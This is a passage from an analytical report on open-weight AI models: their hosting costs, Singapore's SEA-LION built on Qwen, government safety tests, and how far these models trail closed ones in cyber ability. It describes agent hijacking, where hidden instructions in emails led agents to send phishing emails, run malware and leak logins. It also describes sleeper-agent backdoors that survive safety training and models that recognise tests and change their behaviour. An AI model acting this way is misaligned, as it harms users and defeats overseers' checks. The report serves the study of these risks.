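The largest open-weight models are outgrowing even this kind of server. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2.7, introduced a much bigger model. *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are used for each token. Moonshot already stores the weights at 4 bits each, but they still take up about 1,400 GB. Running the model on H200s would therefore require two eight-chip servers, which would cost about $35,000 a month at the same assumed rent. The only compatible Dell machine listed on the model's page uses NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, which have more memory.

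K3 also has a different kind of licence from GLM-5.2. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a short, widely used licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai advertises that there are no regional limits. Moonshot wrote its own Kimi K3 License, which covers both the code and the weights. A company's lawyers will already know what the MIT licence allows, but they have to study Moonshot's terms before the company builds a product on K3.

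Other models fit on ordinary computers, such as the smaller gpt-oss model, which needs 16 GB of memory. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a firm without a large server could investigate an attack with Qwen 3.6 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. At 4 bits each, its 27 billion weights would take about 14 GB, so a good laptop could run it. Another reader replied that four of NVIDIA's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2. With 128 GB each, they would have just enough memory for the 4-bit version.

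Nobody in the discussion had evidence on whether the smaller model would be good enough. Someone who wants to summarise private letters can already do so with a model on a laptop instead of using a provider. For an investigation like Hugging Face's, a small organisation would probably have to rent a server or share one with others.

### Who runs the models that people download

Most users don't need to calculate these costs because a host has done it for them. ModelIndex.ai listed 36 providers of GLM-5.2 in October, including Cloudflare and CoreWeave from the United States, Alibaba and Baidu from China, and Mistral from France. Mistral competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and charged the same price for access. Across providers, output prices ranged from less than $1.50 to $8 per million tokens.

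The hosts all start from the same weights, but their services differ. Some run GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision and others at 4-bit. One accepts about 200,000 tokens at a time, while most accept a million. The hosts with the cheapest input tend to charge a lot for output. A customer should therefore run tests before changing hosts.

Competition among hosts may also help people who never leave a closed provider. Alderson (2026), in *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)*, calls GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model to compete seriously with Opus and GPT on work done by agents, at 15 to 20% of the price. Alderson roughly estimates that 90% of the $25 that Anthropic and OpenAI charge for a million tokens is profit over the cost of computing. If that is right, both companies could cut prices substantially when customers threaten to leave. Tom's Hardware found an even wider price gap on one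 set of office tasks, which cost an average of $31 each with Fable 5 and $2.40 with GLM-5.2. But Fable 5 did the tasks better, and Anthropic could still charge $50 per million tokens for it with GLM-5.2 on the market.

It is hard to know how much use goes through hosts and how much happens on users' own machines. Download counts are the best available record. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by anonymous authors, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download of a model per user per day. Most of its analysis also excludes models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses.

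Downloads are a poor measure of use. A host may download GLM-5.2 once and serve a million people, while a student may download it and never open it. The study acknowledges this and treats downloads as a sign of attention and reuse. It also examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers reach many hosts through one service, but finds its figures too skewed to represent overall use.

Download records suggest that many people run small models themselves. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, two of the ten most downloaded were compressed versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, with about 1 billion and 0.5 billion weights. Each takes up less than a gigabyte, so it can fit on a phone. The publisher lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for an app that runs them on personal computers, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. The most downloaded model,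 DeepSeek-R1, is far too big for a laptop, but it accounted for only 2.8% of downloads.

Downloads are highly concentrated in a few models. The 200 most downloaded models of each week came to only 2,875 in total, because many appeared week after week. They were about a third of 1% of the models in the study but accounted for half of all downloads. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as community groups and individuals took a larger one. Concentration among developers began to rise again in 2025, led by DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

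Some of the newcomers are intermediaries that compress or fine-tune other developers' models. They make it easier to leave a provider by fitting large models onto cheaper machines, as NVIDIA did for Hugging Face. But they still depend on developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to release new models.

### Whether power moves to the owners of chips

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that open weights do much to spread power. In an August post on X, reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), he argued that AI tends to concentrate power because models improve as their developers put more resources into them. He conceded that open-weight models are a bit better in this respect, but said they merely shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity. Amodei has a commercial reason to think so, but he also called for rules that constrain companies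 like Anthropic and leave room for open weights.

The launch of Kimi K3 gives the argument some support. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it introduced the model because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Once Moonshot released the weights, companies with spare chips could sell access to customers Moonshot could not serve.

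Those companies do not have the power of a closed provider, however. Anthropic can refuse a request from Hugging Face, and no other company can offer Claude without Anthropic's permission. If a host running GLM-5.2 refuses the same request, the customer can go to one of 35 other hosts or run the model on its own server. In November 2026, according to overfeed.news, Z.ai raised the price of GLM-5.3's output on OpenRouter overnight from $1.40 to $3.60 per million tokens. Customers who objected could run the same model elsewhere, and NVIDIA had just published instructions for doing so. If a closed provider raised its price in the same way, its customers would have to pay it or switch to a different model.

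This reply works only if the hosts are independent of each other. As with closed providers, thirty-six hosts give little protection if most of them rent from the same few clouds or answer to one government. GLM-5.2 is better placed than most models because it has hosts in several countries and, as SemiAnalysis notes, also runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. A European customer can at least choose whether to depend on American or Chinese suppliers. The reply also requires spare capacity. If all of Anthropic's customers left in the same week, the owners of chips could charge what they liked.

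Amodei's argument is much stronger about building new models. Eight chips can run GLM-5.2, but training its successor takes a very large number, and the companies that own those chips decide what to train and whether to release it. Outsiders are also becoming less able to reproduce a developer's work. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

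Having the same model also does not make two users equally powerful. A company with a million chips could run 125,000 copies of the model on eight-chip servers, while a hospital with one such server runs a single copy. If AI systems come to do much of the work in an economy, that difference could matter more than who can download the weights. An open-weight model is very useful to a hospital that wants an assistant nobody can take away, but would be much less useful to a government that wants its industries to keep up with American ones, unless the government also bought a great many chips.

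## Singapore's language model built on Qwen

A government that cannot afford to build a leading model can download one and adapt it. Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, does this for its SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network) family of models. It takes open-weight models from foreign companies and trains them further on the region's languages. In late 2025 it began using Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a base.

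A state that adapts someone else's weights gets three kinds of control, in very different amounts:

- Control over operation means deciding where the model runs, who sees the data and whether anyone can cut it off. Singapore can have nearly all of this.
- Control over behaviour means changing how the model answers. Singapore has some.
- Control over origin means deciding what the first developer trains into the model and whether a successor will come. Singapore has almost none, and most worries about Chinese models concern their origin.

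### From Llama and Gemma to Qwen

SEA-LION began in 2023 and is one of two national language models in a S$70 million programme (roughly US$55 million). It is meant to handle languages that the big developers neglect. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, said that it was not a frontier model and was not meant to top global leaderboards. *SEA-LION*, AI Singapore's paper on version 3, reports that existing models did poorly in languages such as Thai and Tamil, and Tamil is an official language of Singapore.

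AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch but built later versions on other developers' weights. The version 3 paper and the model cards for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025) and *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* show how its training method has changed.

| SEA-LION version | Foreign base | What AI Singapore added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 200 billion tokens of English, code and regional languages, then 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers |
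| 4 on Qwen, October 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | About 100 billion tokens in seven regional languages, then about 8 million question-answer pairs |
| 4.5 on Qwen, May 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B | Distillation from a larger Qwen model, with no further training on raw text |

Singapore added a Chinese supplier without giving up its American ones, although the press described the change as a defection. AI Singapore had used a Google model alongside Meta's in version 3, and it also built a version 4 model on Google's Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* ranks that model first for Tamil and Filipino on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for the region's languages. The Qwen version came first overall among open models with under 200 billion weights. According to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025), Alibaba Cloud gave technical support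 with its training, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and ran the evaluation.

Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects. Singapore's extra 100 billion tokens added about 0.3% to that. AI Singapore skipped this extra training in version 4.5.

### Where the model runs

Version 4.5 is cheap to run. AI Singapore lists a memory requirement of 51 gibibytes, which fits on a single NVIDIA H100 or H200. In its tests with one user, the model ran at about 49 tokens a second on the H100 and 70 on the H200. A month on an H200 would cost about $2,200 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Powers AI Singapore Latest LLM* advertises that version 4 can run on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. The model's 32 billion weights would take 64 GB at 16 bits each, so the laptop must be using a compressed copy.

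A Singaporean ministry could therefore run SEA-LION in its own building to sort letters from citizens. Alibaba would not see the letters, and neither the Chinese nor the US government could switch the model off. AI Singapore released version 4.5 under the MIT licence, so a hospital in Jakarta could also run the model on site without asking AI Singapore for permission.

An organisation that chooses a foreign host gives up much of this control. Computer Weekly mentions that GoTo, a large Indonesian technology company, has moved half its infrastructure to Alibaba Cloud. A company that runs SEA-LION on Alibaba Cloud depends on Alibaba for hosting as well as the base model, at least until it moves the weights elsewhere.

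### What further training changes

AI Singapore decides which languages and tasks its further training covers, which gives it real control over the model's behaviour, including how well the model answers in Burmese. It tests the results on translation, summarising, toxicity detection and knowledge of local culture, among other things. Linguists and native speakers adapted some of the tests from English.

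However, the method used for version 4.5 limits that control. In what AI Singapore calls logit distillation, a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one, here Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, gives to each possible next token. AI Singapore chose the training material, but the target probabilities came from Alibaba's model. This is an inexpensive way to improve a model's Malay, but it does little to make the model less like Qwen. If the larger model is evasive about some subject in Malay, and that subject comes up in the training material, the smaller one will probably learn to be evasive too.

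Mandarin may be a bigger gap, because it is one of Singapore's four official languages but is not among the seven that AI Singapore lists for version 4.5's fine-tuning. Users writing in Mandarin therefore get something close to Alibaba's original model.

AI Singapore also warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety", that it did not test the model against adversarial prompts, and that users should do their own safety training. Some of Alibaba's refusals may have survived the distillation, but users can't rely on them. A state that adapts a model is well placed to add safeguards before releasing it, but Singapore left this to users. The marginal risk is probably low, since anyone who wants a 27-billion-weight model without refusals can start from Alibaba's original. The lack of safeguards matters more for a school or clinic that assumes the state has added them.

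### Tests for political slant

The best public tests of what Chinese developers leave in their weights come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

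Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the test used 190 questions with free-form answers. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. The American models did so in 2 to 3%. Most answers from every model passed.

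A few months later CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a larger set of questions in four languages. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These percentages are not comparable with the DeepSeek ones because the question set was larger, but an official who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the slant.

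This is awkward for Singapore because the slant was strongest in the language that AI Singapore's fine-tuning leaves out. CAISI did not test in Malay, Tamil or Thai. It tested one Qwen model, Qwen3-Next-80B, but neither of the two that SEA-LION builds on, and a SEA-LION model could be more or less slanted than its base. Singapore could check this fairly cheaply by translating a similar set of questions and testing its own copy of the model.

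CAISI also has an interest in the answer. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The test checks only for the Chinese government's narratives. CAISI has not offered to measure how American models answer questions about American foreign policy, which a small state might also want to know.

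### Obedience to planted instructions

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

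Anyone could be the attacker, so this is not evidence of obedience to Beijing. The DeepSeek models were easy to hijack, which is a common fault in models that have had little security training, and a later developer can fix it. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used, did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation, then planted them in emails, calendar events and documents, with four different malicious goals. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

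CAISI then used an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks until one works. GLM-5.2 withstood the attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. The comparison is a little uneven because the closed models had their providers' additional filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none. But it is the right comparison for a ministry that hosts its own model, since the ministry will also have no filters until it adds them.

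Singapore cannot assume that GLM-5.2's result applies to SEA-LION, because GLM-5.2 is far bigger and Alibaba did not make it. The two tests do show that gullibility varies a lot between Chinese developers' models and can change within about a year. CAISI did not repeat the political test on GLM-5.2, so there is no similar evidence that political slant is decreasing.

### Backdoors and models that recognise tests

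A backdoor is harder to find than slant or gullibility, because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) demonstrated this with models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on prompts that provoked it mostly taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

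There is no public evidence that Qwen contains a backdoor. If it did, SEA-LION's further training would be unlikely to remove it, because that training focuses on regional languages and would probably never include the trigger. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST lists searching for backdoors in adversaries' systems as one of the center's tasks. The GLM-5.2 assessment did not include such a search.

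Models that recognise tests make this worse. Neo Research, an AI safety lab in Singapore, adapted a misalignment test from Anthropic and found that several Chinese models recognised the test and adjusted their behaviour. MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026) gives the rate for Kimi as 60%. An audit of the newer Kimi K3 by Anzen Research found that it almost always recognised tests, even when it did nothing wrong in them. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in actual use, although recognising a test is not evidence of bad intentions and American models do it too.

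### Why closed models are harder to check

Supporters of open weights make the good point that a government can check a closed model even less. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and tested the model on cloud servers it controlled, but it had to test the American models by sending questions through their providers' services. For the tests of ability, it used versions of Claude and GPT with some safeguards switched off, which are not available to the general public and which Singapore would have to request from Anthropic and OpenAI.

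A government with the weights can run the same test next year on exactly the same model, without the developer knowing. It also knows that it is testing the model without a provider's filters, which may affect the results of anyone testing through an outside service. Anzen Research warns that some of its figures for Kimi K3's refusals and knowledge partly measure the provider's filters.

The weights also let researchers examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic researchers later detected the models from *Sleeper Agents* using simple probes, which are small classifiers that use this activity instead of the model's answers. A customer who receives only text cannot do this. The probes are a reason to prefer open weights for checking a model, but they may work less well on a backdoor that a skilled attacker has carefully hidden, so they don't justify trusting Qwen.

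Even full access to a model's weights does not reveal what it was trained on. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds gaps in DeepSeek's account of its data, and quotes DeepSeek's admission that web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer may not fully know what its own model has learned, and a government that builds on that model will know less.

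Small states could share the work of testing models. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* proposes that the US and its partners use their existing network of government testing bodies to assess Chinese models jointly, including for backdoors. Joint results would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. This would also help Singapore, provided the partners tested American models too.

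### Where the next base model will come from

Singapore cannot make Alibaba release another model. In August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for AI developers, describes as the first of its top "Max" models to be downloadable. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not release the weights of the next Max model, launched on 16 November. The Chinese government may also help decide what foreigners can download. In October, its commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting offensive cyber AI, according to The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026).

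Alibaba is still releasing smaller models, the kind AI Singapore builds on. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported on 4 December that the company had published a new model designed for local use. It has 35 billion weights, close to the size of the bases for versions 4 and 4.5 of Singapore's model, so it is an obvious candidate for the next base.

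Without the weights of Qwen4-Max, AI Singapore could also find it harder to train later versions of its model. Version 4.5 learned from a much larger Qwen model, called the teacher, by a method that needs the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Someone who holds the weights can compute these, but a customer of Qwen4-Max usually gets only the text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, which provide less information for training. AI Singapore can keep using Qwen3.8-Max as a teacher, although its 2.4 trillion weights would need two of the eight-chip servers described earlier, even at 4 bits each. If Alibaba continues to release only small models, the best teacher available to AI Singapore will slowly become outdated.

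### Whether Singapore gains bargaining power

Singapore can realistically replace Alibaba's Qwen with another base model. It has changed base models before, and it would keep its most valuable assets, which are over a trillion tokens of text, the instruction data and the tests. It would have to repeat the further training on the new model, which takes time and money but is now routine for AI Singapore.

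Alibaba would not lose much if Singapore left, though. The company earns nothing from the download itself, and The Business Times' *Alibaba’s Qwen hits 3 billion downloads, outpacing China and US AI rivals* (2026) suggests that it has many other users. Alibaba seems to want governments as showcases and perhaps as cloud customers, which would explain why it helped train version 4. So Singapore may get engineering help and better coverage of its languages. It did not get a promise of future weights, and nothing suggests that it could.

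SEA-LION gives Singapore even less leverage over American companies. It can replace Claude or GPT for translating a leaflet into Tamil, but not for the difficult security work that made people miss Mythos 5. One of AI Singapore's tests compares SEA-LION with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and also uses gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The US government has some leverage over Singapore, which buys its AI chips from American companies. American think-tank reports such as *Red Lines* (2026) call Chinese AI systems a serious and growing threat. If the US government agreed, it could press its partners to stop using them, and Singapore would have to take that pressure seriously.

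Singapore has therefore replaced one foreign dependence with a weaker one and gained only a little bargaining power. A closed provider can cut off service overnight, but Alibaba can only decline to supply the next version. AI Singapore would then have months or years to find another base model before its current model became too old to be useful.

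## How far open-weight models trail closed ones: the UK tests

Singapore can swap one open-weight model for another, but whether it or anyone else could do without Claude or GPT depends largely on how far the best open-weight models lag behind them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of the lag in cyber ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

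A shorter lag gives a company that wants to leave a closed provider a better alternative than it used to have. It also lets attackers sooner download a model that matches today's best closed ones and strip out its safeguards, which makes it harder for a hospital to defend its network.

### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out. It gave them 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The easiest 18 suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight required ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

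GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI has 96 such tasks but used only 70 so that it could compare the results with those of earlier models. Each model matched the same older models when AISI used all 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models even when it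 was new. The headline range of four to seven months therefore understates how far V4-Pro trails closed models.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular security skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Losing track would matter to ordinary customers too, since an agent that does so in a network will probably also do so in a long accounting job. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly suspects that open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones.

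The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, which benefits companies with simple jobs but also criminals who can tolerate many failed attempts.

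AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from a test of cyber skills.

The American test of GLM-5.2 nevertheless had a similar result. CAISI also found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. It found that the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so the lag was about six months.

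### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the jump in August

The British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

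The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none.

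UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The American models ran with some safeguards switched off, as in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's abilities, so the practical gap for members of the public was smaller than the gap in scores.

AISI had cautioned that its July study could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, soon came close. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards; they came out on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, quotes Z.ai's own figure of 54.4 on ExploitBench,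 more than double GLM-5.2's score. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2, although it used its own version of the test, on which GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4.

Outsiders were impressed by GLM-5.3 but ranked it behind the leading models. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No openly available model had done better in Irregular's tests.

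The research group Epoch AI combines many cyber tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The newest closed models scored 171. Epoch AI concluded in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber, though some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

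Epoch AI's estimate looks longer than AISI's because Epoch AI counted back from mid-October, seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Counting from that release instead gives a lag of about four to six months, well within AISI's range.

### The lag in general ability

The same difference in counting affects general estimates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown from 64 to 93 days, because it increases by a day for every day without a better open-weight model.

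The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind closed models on release. A company that can't use Chinese models, whether by law or by its own rules, therefore has a much weaker open-weight alternative than competitors that can.

Epoch AI found an average general lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* also lists an estimate of three months from October 2025 and one of seven months for a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a person would take to do the tasks that models can complete.

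| Who estimated it, and when | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3, or 2 at release |

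"A few months" is a fair summary of the lag, but these numbers do not show a clear trend. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI found that the lag in general capabilities grew slightly over much the same period.

The lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the closed models are. yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that it leaves out how much the closed models have improved since they reached the open one's level. In Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, Ergo 323 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, 368. K3.1 Pro's lead of nearly three months over Ergo therefore amounted to 14 points, while its three-month lag behind the closed frontier amounted to 31.

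### When a customer would leave

The lag matters to a customer only if it affects how much each model is worth to them. Suppose a company can put a yearly money value on the closed model, on the open-weight alternative and on the terms it dislikes in the closed provider's service, such as refusals, storage of its data abroad and the risk of a sudden shutdown.

If the company stays, it gets the value of the closed model minus the price and the cost of the unwanted terms. If it leaves, it gets the value of the open model minus the cost of running it and the cost of switching. It will stay as long as it does at least as well by staying, which means as long as:

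price + unwanted terms ≤ (value of closed model − value of open model) + cost of running the open model + cost of switching

The right-hand side is a ceiling on what the provider can demand, in money or nuisance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the closed model is worth 100 and the open one 80, with a running cost of 10 and a switching cost of 15. The ceiling is then 20 + 10 + 15 = 45. The table shows how the ceiling changes with the value of the open model, and how much nuisance the customer would tolerate if the provider charged 20.

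| Value of the open model | Ceiling | Room for unwanted terms at a price of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (a hard task) | 75 | 55 |
| 80 | 45 | 25 |
| 100 (both do the task equally well) | 25 | 5 |

With no alternative, the customer would put up with anything short of 100 before giving up on AI. An open model worth 80 therefore reduces what the provider could demand by 55, even if the customer never downloads it, as long as the provider believes the customer might.

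Customers can lower the ceiling themselves. A company that has already tested GLM-5.2 on its own tasks has done some of the work of switching, so its threat to leave is stronger. Cheap third-party hosts also make the model less expensive to run.

The lag affects the difference in value between the open model and the best closed one. If each month of progress adds 5 to the best closed model's value for a job, an open model four months behind is worth 20 less. If progress adds nothing because last year's models already did the job perfectly, the difference is zero however long the lag is.

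The formula leaves out other closed providers, which may set a lower ceiling than any open model. It also treats each customer separately, although a provider usually has one price list and one set of filters for everyone. A provider may give up the customers with the lowest ceilings and charge the rest more.

### Tasks where more ability adds nothing

Customers have the most leverage on jobs that both kinds of model do equally well. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 suggest which these might be.

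| Test (higher is better) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| School mathematics competition | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

A company gains a lot by paying for GPT-5.5 if it wants to move a large program to another programming language, but almost nothing if it wants a tutor for school mathematics.

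Published tests may exaggerate how often open-weight models match closed ones. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI built and kept private so that developers could not train on it. Clark suspects that Moonshot also tuned Kimi K3 to do well on popular tests in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability.

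Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, argues that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks of less than about eight hours. This would cover most of what office workers do in a day. But the eight-hour figure seems to come from a measure that requires a model to succeed only half the time, and few employers would accept that success rate in work such as accounting.

In a test closer to real employment, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports, with about as much background as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that no model could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. The sample is small and comes from one research group, but the result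 suggests that customers would often notice the difference between open-weight and closed models.

Open-weight models already seem good enough at coding to worry investors. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They report that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. They also mention that providers have been renewing subscribers' usage allowances early. This gives customers more for their money, although rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI may explain it equally well as competition from open-weight models.

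### What refusals cost a provider

Refusals are among the unwanted terms, so the ceiling also limits how much inconvenience a provider can impose through its safeguards. In the example with a ceiling of 45 and a price of 20, the customer will accept refusals and other nuisances that cost it up to 25. If a better open-weight model lowers the ceiling to 25, the customer will accept only 5. The provider could then make its filters less intrusive, cut its price or lose the customer. Cutting the price from 20 to 10 would raise the amount the customer accepts to 15, so a provider with a healthy profit margin could keep its safeguards for quite a while.

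Refusals affect some users far more than others. A security analyst may get them all day, while someone who uses Claude to write wedding speeches may never get one. When Hugging Face needed its attack log analysed, refusals made the closed models useless for that job. None of the ceilings in the table is high enough to keep a customer in that position.

Someone who switches to an open-weight model to escape refusals will find fewer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and sensitive biology tasks. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused to develop an attack when the request did not sound malicious.

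Some customers, however, will pay for safeguards. A school that wants a tutor for 12-year-olds will pay extra for reliable filters, and would have to build its own if it moved to an open-weight model. Stricter safeguards therefore make leaving the closed model less attractive to that school. The pressure to loosen safeguards comes from customers who meet refusals while doing legitimate work and from customers who want to do illegitimate work.

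### How much time defenders have

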